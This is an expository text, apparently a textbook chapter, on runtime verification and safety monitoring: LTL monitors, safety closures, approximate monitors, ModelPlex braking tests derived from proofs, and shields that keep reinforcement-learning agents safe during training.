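A Horn theory describes one situation at a time, but many constraints are about the order of events over a whole run. People often write these in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, each step of which lists the facts that hold at that moment. Besides "not", "and" and "or", the logic has four main operators:

- $\mathbf{X}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step.
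- $\mathbf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ means that $q$ holds now or later, and that $p$ holds at every step before then.

The deletion rule becomes $\mathbf{G}(\neg D \lor B \lor A)$ when it must hold throughout a run. "No thread starts before the program has initialised" is $\neg\mathit{spawn}\;\mathbf{U}\;\mathit{init}$, and "every payment is eventually followed by a receipt" is $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{pay} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{receipt})$.

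### Three verdicts and the automaton behind them

A monitor observes only a finite prefix of a trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. The verdict is *true* if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, *false* if none does, and *inconclusive* otherwise. For the thread rule, the verdict is inconclusive until either initialisation happens or a thread starts. It becomes true if initialisation comes first and false if a thread starts first.

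The compiler builds the monitor in six steps.

1. Take the formula $\varphi$ and its negation $\neg\varphi$.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, a finite graph of states that reads infinite traces and accepts those that can pass through an accepting state infinitely often.
3. In each automaton, mark every state from which it could still accept some infinite trace.
4. Treat each result as an automaton on finite traces that accepts whenever it can reach a marked state. The automaton for $\varphi$ now accepts exactly the finite traces that some continuation could turn into a satisfying one.
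5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each is in a single state at any time.
6. Run the two side by side and merge equivalent states. The verdict is false when the automaton for $\varphi$ rejects, true when the one for $\neg\varphi$ rejects, and inconclusive when both accept.

The thread rule needs three states, one for each verdict. But steps 2 and 5 can each cause exponential growth, so a formula of length $n$ can produce a monitor with about $2^{2^n}$ states. For some formulas, no deterministic monitor is much smaller. A system can avoid the second exponential by skipping step 5 and tracking at runtime all the states the automata might be in. This makes the monitor smaller, but each event takes longer to process.

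Monitor size is rarely a problem in practice. Bauer and colleagues compiled 97 formulas from a public collection of specifications for real systems. For 54 of them, the monitor had about as many states as the formula had symbols. Each of the other 43 produced a one-state monitor whose verdict was always inconclusive, so it could never report a violation.

Both certain verdicts are sound, and the monitor reaches them as early as the trace alone allows. It needs no model of the system, so it also works on programs whose code nobody can inspect. However, it has to allow for continuations that the system could never produce, so it may stay inconclusive when knowledge of the system would already settle the outcome.

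Monitors from some other compilers miss some verdicts because of how a rule is written. They check each subformula separately and report a violation only if the trace demonstrates it completely. For example, $\mathbf{G}(p \lor \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{false})$ means the same as $\mathbf{G}\,p$, because "eventually false" never holds. But after $p$ fails, such a monitor treats "eventually false" as undecided and never raises the alarm. Step 3 above avoids this.

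### Safety properties and the safety closure

A *bad prefix* is a finite trace whose every continuation violates the rule. A *safety property* is a rule for which every violating trace has a bad prefix, so a monitor with enough memory eventually detects every violation. "No deletion without a backup or an approval" is a safety property because once a deletion happens without either, no later event can undo the violation.

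Researchers usually call a rule *monitorable* if it meets a weaker condition: after any finite trace, some continuation would still lead to a definite verdict. This covers more than safety properties, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor detects every violation. For example, a rule might require a server either to send a heartbeat at every step forever, or to shut down eventually and send a heartbeat or retry at every step until then. This is a concrete version of a formula that Bauer and colleagues use. The rule is monitorable because a shutdown would confirm it and a step with none of the three events would refute it. A server that retries forever violates the rule, but the monitor never reaches a verdict, just as it never does for a server that complies by sending heartbeats forever.

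The *safety closure* of a rule $S$ contains every trace that finite observation can never refute:

$$\mathrm{cl}(S) = \{\text{traces whose every finite prefix has some continuation in } S\}.$$

The closure is the smallest safety property that contains $S$, so it is the tightest liberal approximation $U$ that finite traces can refute. Ciccone and colleagues proved that no alarm is lost with this approximation. For the server, the closure requires a heartbeat or a retry at every step until a shutdown, if one occurs. It therefore permits endless retries, which the original rule forbids.

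Ciccone and colleagues also use the closure, together with its conservative counterpart, to decide when a monitor should stop. For example, a rule might require $b$ to follow eventually if the run begins with event $a$, and $d$ to occur infinitely often if it begins with $c$. A run that begins with $a$ is worth monitoring, because $b$ would confirm that the rule holds. After $c$, no finite trace can show whether the rule holds, so their monitor reports this and stops using resources.

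### The receipt rule

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a receipt" has no bad prefixes, because however long a customer has waited, the receipt could still come at the next step. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) uses a rule of the same form, about requests and grants, to illustrate *liveness* properties, which no finite trace can refute. The closure of the receipt rule therefore allows every trace, so a monitor for it never raises an alarm.

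If the monitor has to confirm the rule from a finite trace, the best conservative approximation allows no traces, because the next payment might never get its receipt. The permissive approximation allows them all, so every trace falls in the gap between the two.

Adding a deadline makes the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a receipt" enforceable. The new rule, "every payment is followed by a receipt within three steps", is a conservative approximation, since any trace that meets the deadline also satisfies the original rule. It is also a safety property, so a monitor can detect every missed deadline.

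| Receipt arrives | Full rule | Safety closure | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step 2 | allows | allows | allows |
| At step 4 | allows | allows | refuses |
| Never | refuses | allows | refuses |

The deadline rule misses no violations, but it wrongly refuses a receipt that comes at step four. If one receipt can cover all earlier payments, the monitor needs five states: one for nothing owed, three for a debt that is zero, one or two steps old, and one for the alarm. In general, a deadline of $k$ steps needs $k+2$ states. Longer deadlines refuse fewer late receipts but delay the alarm for receipts that never come. No deadline is best, because a longer one always allows more. Someone who writes "eventually" in a payment policy probably has a deadline in mind, so the deadline rule may be closer to the intended constraint than the LTL formula is.

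### The refund rule and a capped counter

If every payment needed its own receipt, the monitor would have to count. It would also have to count to check that there are never more refunds than purchases. The refund rule is a safety property because the first excess refund violates it permanently. However, no LTL formula expresses it, and no monitor with a fixed number of states can check it exactly, because an exact monitor must track purchases minus refunds, and that balance has no upper limit.

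If the counter stops at 2, it stores 2 instead of 3 after three purchases. Two refunds bring it down to 0, and the monitor wrongly refuses the third. The capped counter is a conservative approximation because the stored balance can fall below the real one but never rise above it, so every refund the monitor permits is covered by a purchase.

A different design gives a liberal approximation by permitting everything once the counter overflows. It is exact until then, so its alarms are always correct, but it misses every violation after the overflow.

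| Trace | Full rule | Capped counter | Stops checking on overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 purchases, 2 refunds | allows | allows | allows |
| 3 purchases, 3 refunds | allows | refuses | allows |
| 3 purchases, 4 refunds | refuses | refuses | allows |

A three-way gate could run both and recount the sales log when they disagree. This would be excessive for one shop with one balance, because a 64-bit counter never overflows in practice. Memory becomes a limit when a rule needs many separate counts, such as one for each customer.

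### What an extra register buys

In *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, Henzinger and Saraç (2021) study monitors whose memory consists of a few registers. Each register holds a whole number of any size, which the monitor can increase by one, reset to zero or compare with the number in another register. The monitor estimates a number, and its estimate may improve as the trace gets longer.

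An exact monitor for the longest response time of each of two kinds of server request needs four registers, which hold the longest wait so far and the current wait for each kind. With three, a monitor can keep both maxima but must use one register to time both kinds. If it gives priority to the first kind whenever both are pending, it may underestimate the longest wait for the second. When it checks a rule that second-kind requests never wait more than ten steps, its alarms are still sound, but it can miss violations.

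Henzinger and Saraç prove that, for some properties, every additional register makes a more precise monitor possible. They extend the refund rule to a chain of $k$ event types, for example orders, shipments, returns and refunds, in which no type may outnumber the one before it. The monitor must estimate the step at which the first violation occurs. With $k$ registers it can do this exactly, using $k-1$ for the differences between neighbouring types and one for the number of steps. With fewer, no monitor of the kind they consider is exact, and adding a register always allows a more precise one. They also construct a single property, with an unlimited number of event types, for which no number of registers is enough for an exact monitor but each additional one still improves the precision that can be achieved.

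In these theorems, "more precise" means only that the better monitor's final estimate is at least as close on every trace and strictly closer on at least one. The theorems show that adding registers can always improve precision for some properties, but they don't establish how much accuracy each register adds, and the improvement could be confined to traces that a real system rarely produces.

### Discounted sums

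Some rules concern an average over the steps around each moment, with nearby steps counting for more. Let $x_t$ be the share of a resource, between 0 and 1, that the first of two clients receives at step $t$. The sum

$$x_t + s\,x_{t+1} + s^2 x_{t+2} + \dots$$

measures how well the first client fares from step $t$ onwards. With $s = 0.9$ the weights add up to 10, so a fairness rule might require the sum to stay between 4 and 6, which corresponds to an average share of 40 to 60%.

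After reading part of the future, the monitor can narrow the sum to a range. A sound and exact monitor has to wait until the whole range is inside the target or outside it. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed waiting time is long enough. For any fixed wait, there is a trace whose range is still partly inside the target and partly outside it when the wait ends. The number of undecided steps can therefore grow without limit, and no monitor with finite memory can decide them all exactly.

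The problem disappears if the monitor may be wrong about sums that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the edge. Let $d$ be the difference between the largest and smallest possible values of $x_t$, and let $r$ be the discount factor for past steps if the rule also looks back. The monitor can then decide every step from $T$ onwards after at most $\tau$ further observations, where $\tau$ is the smallest whole number with

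$$\frac{d\,r^{T+1}}{1-r} + \frac{d\,s^{\tau+1}}{1-s} \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the influence of what happened before monitoring began. Waiting can't remove it, but it gets smaller for later steps. The second term is the part of the future the monitor has not seen yet.

The fairness example has no past term, and a tolerance of 0.1 (one hundredth of the average) gives a wait of 37 steps. Making the tolerance ten times smaller raises the wait only to 58 steps, because the unseen part shrinks exponentially. The bound is tight when the values fill an interval, as they do here. Memory grows with the wait, because the monitor keeps one running sum for each undecided step. Cano and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. For every $k$, some monitoring task with a wait of $k$ steps needs at least $k$ registers, even if the registers can hold arbitrary real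 numbers.

These errors can go in either direction, but they are easy to make one-sided. Narrowing the monitor's target by $\varepsilon$ at each end makes every "inside" verdict correct for the original target. The resulting conservative monitor can wrongly reject only sums within $2\varepsilon$ of the edge.

If the rule concerns the expected values behind noisy observations, the statistical error does not shrink to zero however long the monitor runs, because a discounted sum gives most of its weight to a limited number of observations.

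### Noisy sensors and zonotopes

Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, monitor a factory robot that must keep both coordinates below 4. The monitor calculates the robot's position from acceleration readings, each with an unknown error. Storing every quantity as an interval would lose track of where the same error appears more than once. For example, subtracting a reading between 2 and 6 from itself would give an interval from −4 to 4. If the monitor instead writes the reading as $4 + 2e$, with $e$ between −1 and 1, the subtraction gives exactly 0.

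Every new reading adds an error variable, and the position depends on all of them, so the exact monitor needs more memory at every step. Finkbeiner and colleagues limit the number of variables. The monitor's possible states form a *zonotope*, a symmetric shape made by starting from a centre and adding fixed vectors, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. When there are too many vectors, the monitor replaces the zonotope with a larger one that has the same centre and fewer vectors.

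Whether the monitor raises false alarms or misses real ones depends on its alarm threshold. In the language RLola, a monitor raises an alarm if more than a share $p$ of the possible range lies beyond the limit. Suppose the limit is 4 and the exact range for a coordinate is 3.0 to 4.2, so that 17% of it lies beyond the limit. If the approximation widens the range by 0.3 at each end, the share rises to 28%, and with $p = 0.2$ the monitor raises a false alarm. If the exact range is 3.8 to 5.0, the same widening reduces the share from 83% to 72%, and with $p = 0.8$ the monitor misses an alarm. Widening both ends equally pulls the share towards one half. The monitor therefore keeps every alarm that the exact calculation would raise when $p$ is at most 0.5, and adds none when $p$ is at least 0.5.

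When $p$ is exactly 0.5, the approximation changes no verdicts. But the alarm then depends only on whether the middle of the range is beyond the limit, which ignores the uncertainty the monitor was built to track. A safety rule needs a small $p$, which will cause some false alarms.

Finkbeiner and colleagues measured false-alarm rates on simulated traces of 1,000 steps. The three best ways of shrinking the zonotope had rates of 2.5 to 2.7%, compared with 6.6% for replacing it with a box. With a limit of 50 variables, every method took less than 100 microseconds per event, while the exact monitor's time per event kept growing. Higher limits generally gave tighter ranges and slower checks. Scott's method kept improving almost in proportion to the number of variables, whereas Girard's soon levelled off.

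More precise arithmetic does not always help. The monitor checked whether a recorded car journey of 5,500 events met the legal conditions for an emissions test. It took 0.11 seconds on average, but at some noise levels it could not confirm that the trip was valid, even though it was. An older and much slower tool failed in the same cases. The cause was probably the "if" conditions in the rule, where both tools had to approximate. The trip was also close to breaking the legal conditions.

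### Unsynchronised clocks

When a monitor watches several machines, the order of events may be unclear. If the machines' clocks can differ by up to half a second, two events recorded 0.2 seconds apart on different machines could have happened in either order. An exact monitor uses a general-purpose solver to search all the possible orders, and returns a certain verdict only if every order gives the same result.

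The monitor in *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search. It divides time into segments and lists the sequences of values that each signal could take within each segment. It then combines these lists freely, even in ways that no single order of events would produce. This overestimates the set of possible worlds, so both certain verdicts stay sound, but more traces become inconclusive.

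On randomly generated traces, the approximate monitor took less than 1.4 milliseconds on average and was between 2,320 and 397,000 times faster than the exact one wherever the exact one finished. For three of the four rules without deadlines, at most 15% of traces became inconclusive when the exact monitor had an answer, and for the fourth the figure reached 43%. These percentages understate the loss of precision, because the first or last values of a random trace are often enough to decide such rules. On traces that those values did not decide, the approximate monitor lost about half of the verdicts for every rule.

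The approximate monitor did worse on rules with deadlines, such as the receipt rule with its three-step limit. For "every $p$ is followed by $q$ within one time unit", it was inconclusive on 7% of the traces that the exact monitor accepted and on 68.9% of those that the exact monitor rejected. With a limit of two time units, the figures were 12.3% and 75.2%. It is inconclusive more often on violations because it can combine possible times for $q$ from different orders of events, and so find a response that no single order contains. For such rules, blocking inconclusive traces is safer, because permitting them would let most violations through.

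The best form of approximation also depends on the rule. In a simulated water system, the rule required the total pressure of several tanks to stay above 10. The basic method scaled so badly that in the hardest case it was slower than the exact monitor, which took up to 45 seconds. A rule about a sum depends only on the lowest and highest possible pressures, so Bonakdarpour and colleagues kept those two values for each tank, and the check took less than 10 microseconds.

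They also tried the approximate monitor as a filter, running the exact one only on inconclusive traces. This preserves every exact verdict, but they estimate that it would have been only 1.27 times faster overall on the random traces, because the filter mainly settled traces that the exact monitor could already decide quickly. The approximate monitor was inconclusive on 32.9% of the traces, and those accounted for 78.6% of the exact monitor's running time. In Kautz and Selman's Horn experiment, by contrast, the bounds settled the slowest queries.

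## Vehicle monitors derived from safety proofs

"Never hit an obstacle" is a safety property, so a monitor compiled from temporal logic would detect every collision, but only when it happened. To intervene while the vehicle can still stop, a monitor needs a model of how the vehicle moves. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a monitor from a safety proof. An engineer first proves that a model of the vehicle is safe. A theorem prover then converts the model into an arithmetic test on measured values such as speed and distance, so all the difficult reasoning about motion takes place before deployment.

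### The braking test

A car is driving at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. It can accelerate at up to $A$, its brakes slow it by at least $b$, and its controller makes a new decision at least every $e$ seconds. The car can still stop if $d \ge v^2/(2b)$. Accelerating is acceptable only if the car could still stop after a full $e$ seconds of it. In that time it covers up to $ev + Ae^2/2$ and reaches a speed of up to $v + Ae$, so the condition is

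$$d \;\ge\; ev + \frac{Ae^2}{2} + \frac{(v+Ae)^2}{2b} \;=\; \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{Ae^2}{2}+ev\right).$$

For $v = 20$ m/s, $b = 5$ m/s², $A = 2$ m/s² and $e = 0.1$ s, this comes to 42.8 m. Checking only once a second would raise it to 69.4 m.

Within the model, the test is no stricter than necessary. At any shorter distance, the car could accelerate fully for $e$ seconds, brake at only $b$ and hit the obstacle. The test is therefore an example of $L(W)$, where the possible worlds are all the combinations of braking, acceleration and timing within the stated limits. False refusals occur because a real car usually does better than the worst of these combinations.

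If the engineer assumes $b = 4$ instead of 5, the required distance rises to 53.0 m. The monitor then makes false refusals between 42.8 and 53.0 m if the brakes deliver 5, but the car needs the extra 10 m if they deliver only 4. In that case, a monitor that assumed 5 would let the car accelerate at 42.8 m, and the car would then hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s with its brakes fully on.

### From the model to running code

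ModelPlex derives tests like this one in five steps.

1. Write the model in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. The model is a loop in which the controller picks any acceleration that passes the test, and the car then moves according to differential equations for at most $e$ seconds.
2. Prove that no run of the loop ever hits the obstacle. The proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that the car can still stop.
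3. Write down the question the monitor has to answer: given the values before and after a step, does some run of the model lead from one to the other? This is the right test, but it contains differential equations and unknown choices, so it is too slow to answer while driving.
4. Simplify the question with the theorem prover. The prover reduces the loop to a single pass, replaces the differential equations with their solutions, and removes each "there exists" by filling in a measured value or by an algebraic method called quantifier elimination. It drops any condition that it can prove for all values. The conditions that remain contain only arithmetic and comparisons, and together they form the monitor.
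5. Translate the result into code.

Each simplification produces an equivalent or stronger condition, so simplifying can introduce false refusals but no missed violations. Evaluating the final formula takes time proportional to its length. Rounding could still turn a correct refusal into a permission, so Mitsch and Platzer calculate with intervals that contain the exact values. This, too, can only make the monitor stricter.

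Mitsch and Platzer automated the derivation of tests for a controller's decisions. The derivation took between 0.3 and 23.4 seconds on four examples, including cruise control and a ground robot. The resulting formulas had 12 to 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. An earlier version of the method repeated similar conditions many times, and its formula for a speed-limit controller had 2,452 operators, compared with 163 in the newer version.

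Mitsch and Platzer left the translation into machine code unverified. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the result on robot hardware. The match between the model and the physical world remains unproved, so the program checks it while running.

### What passing the test guarantees

ModelPlex can produce three monitors from one model, each with its own theorem.

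- The controller monitor checks a proposed action before the vehicle carries it out, as the braking test does. If the car can currently stop and the action passes, the car will still be able to stop at the next check, provided that it moves as the model describes until then.
- The model monitor compares each measurement with the previous one. For the car, it checks that speed and distance changed as the equations predict and that no more than $e$ seconds passed. If the car starts in a state that the proof covers and every pair of measurements passes, its latest measured state is safe.
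- The prediction monitor allows the motion to deviate from the equations by a bounded amount. If an action passes, every state that the car could reach before the next check still satisfies the invariant.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with the Simplex architecture. Like Simplex, ModelPlex monitors trigger a switch to a verified backup, but they come with a correctness proof and check the physics as well as the controller.

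### When the motion departs from the model

Mitsch and Platzer tested two of the monitors on a simulated water tank that must not overflow. The controller adjusted the flow every two seconds. After four seconds it chose too large an inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with a fail-safe action that drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the water rose slightly faster than the model's equations allowed. The controller monitor missed this because the chosen flow was acceptable. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds and started draining the tank in time, but only because the disturbance was small.

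The braking example shows how detection can come too late. Suppose the monitor assumes braking of at least 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². While the car accelerates, its motion fits the model, so the model monitor detects nothing. At 42.8 m the controller monitor permits another 0.1 seconds of acceleration, after which the car starts to brake at 40.8 m and 20.2 m/s. A tenth of a second later the car is travelling at 19.8 m/s instead of the 19.7 m/s expected under full braking, and the model monitor raises the alarm. The car now needs 49.0 m to stop but has only 38.8 m, and it is already braking, which is the fail-safe action.

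A prediction monitor helps with short disturbances, such as a brief skid. Its theorem covers only the time until the next check, so it does not protect against brakes that stay weak for the whole stop. The engineer has to account for weak brakes by using a lower $b$ in the original model. If the deviation between measurements has no limit, no monitor can guarantee safety.

The model monitor must also tolerate ordinary sensor noise, which would otherwise keep triggering the fail-safe action. Mitsch and Platzer add the expected errors to the model before proving it safe. Suppose the water tank has room for 0.5 litres and the controller acts every two seconds. The exact model allows an inflow of up to 0.25 litres per second. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.05 litres, the valve can deliver 10% too much and the clock can run 1% slow, the limit falls to 0.20 litres per second. *Verified Runtime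 Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* extends ModelPlex to systems where the monitor cannot measure every quantity directly.

### Braking tests for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, so an unprotected agent may take thousands of unsafe actions before it learns to avoid them. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) places a controller monitor between the agent and its environment as a shield. Whenever the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one.

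Their simplest example replaces the maximum acceleration $A$ in the braking test with the proposed acceleration. At 20 m/s, this would let a car coast at distances of 42.0 m or more, while full acceleration would require a greater distance. The test also adds a margin for perception errors, because the system locates objects in camera images. Hunt and colleagues trained the object detector on artificial scenes they made by pasting a single picture of each object onto a background.

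In four simulated tasks, the unshielded agent took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, while the shielded agent, which used the same learning algorithm, took none. These figures are medians over at least four runs. The agents' final rewards were similar in three tasks. In the cruise-control task, the shielded agent earned 967 and the unshielded agent earned 529, because the best policy there is also safe and the shield made it easier to find.

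In one of the tasks, the agent can earn more reward by behaving unsafely. It is rewarded for cleaning up messes, and hitting an obstacle scatters new ones. The shield blocks this strategy regardless of the reward, so nobody has to find a penalty large enough to discourage it.

Hunt and colleagues prove that if the learning algorithm finds the best policy without the shield, then with the shield it finds the best safe policy. In the proof, "safe" means whatever the monitor permits. With a conservative monitor, the algorithm therefore finds the best policy within $L$, which may earn less reward than the best policy within $S$.

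The safety theorem assumes that the detector places every relevant object within a known distance of its true position. This assumption is hard to meet outside simple simulated scenes, because a detector that overlooks a pedestrian violates it, although Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild. The theorem also assumes an accurate model of the motion, and their system has no model monitor to detect when the actual motion departs from that model.

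### Loosening the test with measurements

If the brakes are good but nobody has confirmed it, the 10 m between the two braking distances is wasted. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves quantities such as braking strength as unknowns in the safety proof. The proof then holds for any valid bounds on them, so the shield can tighten the bounds during operation without a new proof. The method requires that better information can only make the shield more permissive, so new information never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

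In one example, a train's actual acceleration is an unknown linear function of the acceleration its controller commands. The shield starts with a cautious estimate of the braking strength and improves it using noisy measurements.

The same statistical method also applies to the car. Suppose the engineer knows only that the braking strength $b$ is at least 4 m/s². Each measurement of $b$ has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the measurements average 5.0 m/s². To keep the chance of a wrong bound to at most one in 100 million, the engineer must set the bound $5.61 \times 0.5/\sqrt{n}$ below the average of $n$ measurements.

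| Measurements | Proven lower bound on braking (m/s²) | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 53.0 m |
| 25 | 4.44 | 48.0 m |
| 100 | 4.72 | 45.2 m |
| 400 | 4.86 | 44.0 m |

The first hundred measurements recover most of the 10 m, and the next three hundred add little.

Every such estimate uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed. The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it has to choose without seeing the measured values, because otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones. The shield uses each measurement in at most one control cycle.

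When a train measures the slope of its track, readings taken further away are less informative about its present position. Combining many readings works well on smooth track with a noisy sensor, while small batches work better on irregular track with a precise sensor. The learned strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy in both cases.

A total budget of $\varepsilon$ guarantees that a run stays safe throughout with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, provided the environment fits the model and the measurement errors follow the assumed distribution. In the car example, the brakes must also stay as strong as they were when measured. If they later weakened to 4 m/s², the original limit of 53.0 m would still be safe, but the learned limit of 45.2 m would not.

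Feng and colleagues compared adaptive shields with fixed ones and with no shield.

| Task | Return without shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return with fixed shield | Crashes in training without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular track, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smooth track, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
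| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The theorem implies this for simulators that fit the model, so the result does not show how well such models describe real trains or aircraft. The returns are more informative because they measure how much false refusals reduce performance. Adaptation recovered about half of the return lost to a fixed shield in the hill task, and between 79 and 95% in the other train tasks and the aircraft task. The fixed shield made the robot's task impossible, because the robot could not safely cross the river without learning where the bridge was. Shielding added at most 15% to the running time during training.

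### Missing samples and bounding models

The monitors described so far receive a measurement in every control cycle, but a remote monitor may receive a vehicle's position only every few seconds, and a collision could happen between samples. Waga, André and Hasuo (2021), in *Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems*, account for motion between samples with a bounding model, which gives a range of possible speeds for each driving mode. The monitor raises an alarm if any motion that fits both the samples and the model would break the safety rule, so an alarm may be false. If there is no alarm, the vehicles were safe throughout, as long as the bounding model covers everything they could do.

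In Waga and colleagues' example, one car starts at 40 m and another follows from 35 m. Ten seconds later, the front car could be as far back as 115 m and the rear car as far forward as 125 m, so the starting positions alone do not rule out a collision. The positions measured after ten seconds do rule it out. Their monitor can use this later sample to give a more precise verdict on the interval, but too late to change what happened in it. A braking monitor can't wait for the later sample, because it has to act before the collision.

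Longer intervals between samples cause more false alarms. Suppose two cars always travel at between 7.5 and 9 m/s, and both average 8.25 m/s between two samples ten seconds apart. Halfway through, each car could be up to 3.75 m ahead of or behind where it would be at a constant 8.25 m/s, so the monitor must raise an alarm whenever the cars are 7.5 m apart or less. With samples every two seconds, it must do so only at 1.5 m or less.

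Waga and colleagues found the same pattern in 100 runs of a simulated robot whose velocity had to stay between −1 and 1 in each direction. They varied the sampling interval from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Runs that came close to the limit produced false alarms even with frequent sampling. They suggest that 600 milliseconds is a reasonable interval if false alarms are acceptable in runs that come within 0.15 of the limit. The 0.15 margin describes which runs are at risk, not how many alarms are false, so it is not directly comparable with the false-alarm rates that Finkbeiner and colleagues measured. *Offline and online energy-efficient monitoring of scattered uncertain logs* (2022) applies bounding models to logs whose readings are uncertain as well as sparse.

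No algorithm can decide every case of this monitoring problem, so Waga and colleagues' tool may not finish, but any answer it gives is correct. For two cars, it checked 100,000 samples in 21 seconds. The time grows roughly exponentially with the number of cars. A log of 100 samples, covering about five minutes of driving, took 13 to 21 seconds for five cars and more than nine minutes for seven, which is too slow for real-time monitoring.

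## Shields that forbid every unsafe action in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its actions. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. Some of the actions it tries during training may do harm, and a penalty teaches it to avoid harmful actions only after it has taken some.

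Hunt and colleagues prevented this with a shield derived by hand from a safety proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield automatically by searching a finite model of the environment.

### Solving a game backward

Alshiekh and colleagues use a running example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. It loses up to 1 litre per second and gains between 1 and 2 litres per second while the inflow valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's own task is to save energy, but the shield does not depend on that task. They build the shield in five steps.

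1. Write the rule in temporal logic and translate it into an automaton. For the tank, the automaton records how recently the valve changed. The rule must be a safety property, so that every violation happens at a definite moment.
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, which lists how the water level could change under each valve setting. This abstract model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it has to include everything the real environment might do.
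3. Combine the two into a game, in which each state pairs a state of the rule with a state of the model. The environment picks the next observation, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Solve the game backward. Mark every state in which the agent has lost. Then mark every state from which the environment can reach a marked state whatever the agent does, and repeat until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked states form the *winning region*, from which the agent can stay safe forever.
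5. For each state in the winning region, store the actions that keep the agent inside it whatever the environment does next.

The stored table forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. At run time the shield only tracks the game's state and looks up the permitted actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) state in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game.

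### Running towards a cliff

A smaller example shows what the backward search adds. An agent stands on a track of five cells, with a cliff at cell 6. It can wait, which keeps it in place, or run, which moves it two cells. After a run, it can't avoid sliding one more cell on the next step.

The search first marks the cliff and then "sliding at cell 5", because the agent has no choice there and slides over the edge. It marks no other state. "Standing at cell 3" stays unmarked because the agent can wait there. The shield then removes Run wherever it leads to a marked state, so Run remains available at cells 1 and 2.

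| Cell | Result of Run | Exact shield | One-step check | Shield with cells 2 and 3 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lands on 3, slides to 4 | allows | allows | allows |
| 2 | lands on 4, slides to 5 | allows | allows | refuses |
| 3 | lands on 5, slides off the cliff | refuses | allows | refuses |
| 4 or 5 | goes straight over the cliff | refuses | refuses | refuses |

A one-step check, which tests only whether the next cell is the cliff, permits Run at cell 3 and so fails to prevent a fall. A model that is too coarse causes the opposite error, refusing a safe action. If the model treats cells 2 and 3 as one, a run from the merged cell could end in a slide at cell 4 or at cell 5. The shield then has to refuse Run in both cells, even though it is safe at cell 2.

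The track has no chance events, but suppose we add one by making the slide sometimes two cells long. The environment in the game can always choose the longer slide, so the shield also blocks Run at cell 2, no matter how rare long slides are.

### Safe and maximally permissive

Let $F$ be the set of game states in which the agent has not broken the rule. The winning region $W$ is the largest set that satisfies

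$$W = \{s \in F : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } W\},$$

and the shield permits exactly the actions that lead only to states in $W$.

If the agent starts in $W$, it stays safe, because every permitted action keeps it in $W$. It also never gets stuck, because every state in $W$ has at least one permitted action. A table of permitted actions for each state is enough, because whichever permitted actions the agent took earlier, it is still in a state from which it can stay safe.

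The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning that no safe shield for the same model permits more. If the shield refuses an action, the model allows some response by the environment that takes the agent out of $W$, and from there the environment can force a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues make this precise by constructing an environment that fits the model and gives a positive probability to every finite behaviour the model allows. In that environment, permitting the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

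The shield therefore has no gap relative to its model. Its false refusals and missed violations all come from the abstraction. The shield can refuse a safe action if the abstraction includes behaviour that the real environment never shows or merges states that differ, and it can miss a violation if the abstraction leaves out something the environment can do. For example, if slides are always one cell long in the model of the track but the agent slides two, the shield permits the run from cell 2 that kills the agent.

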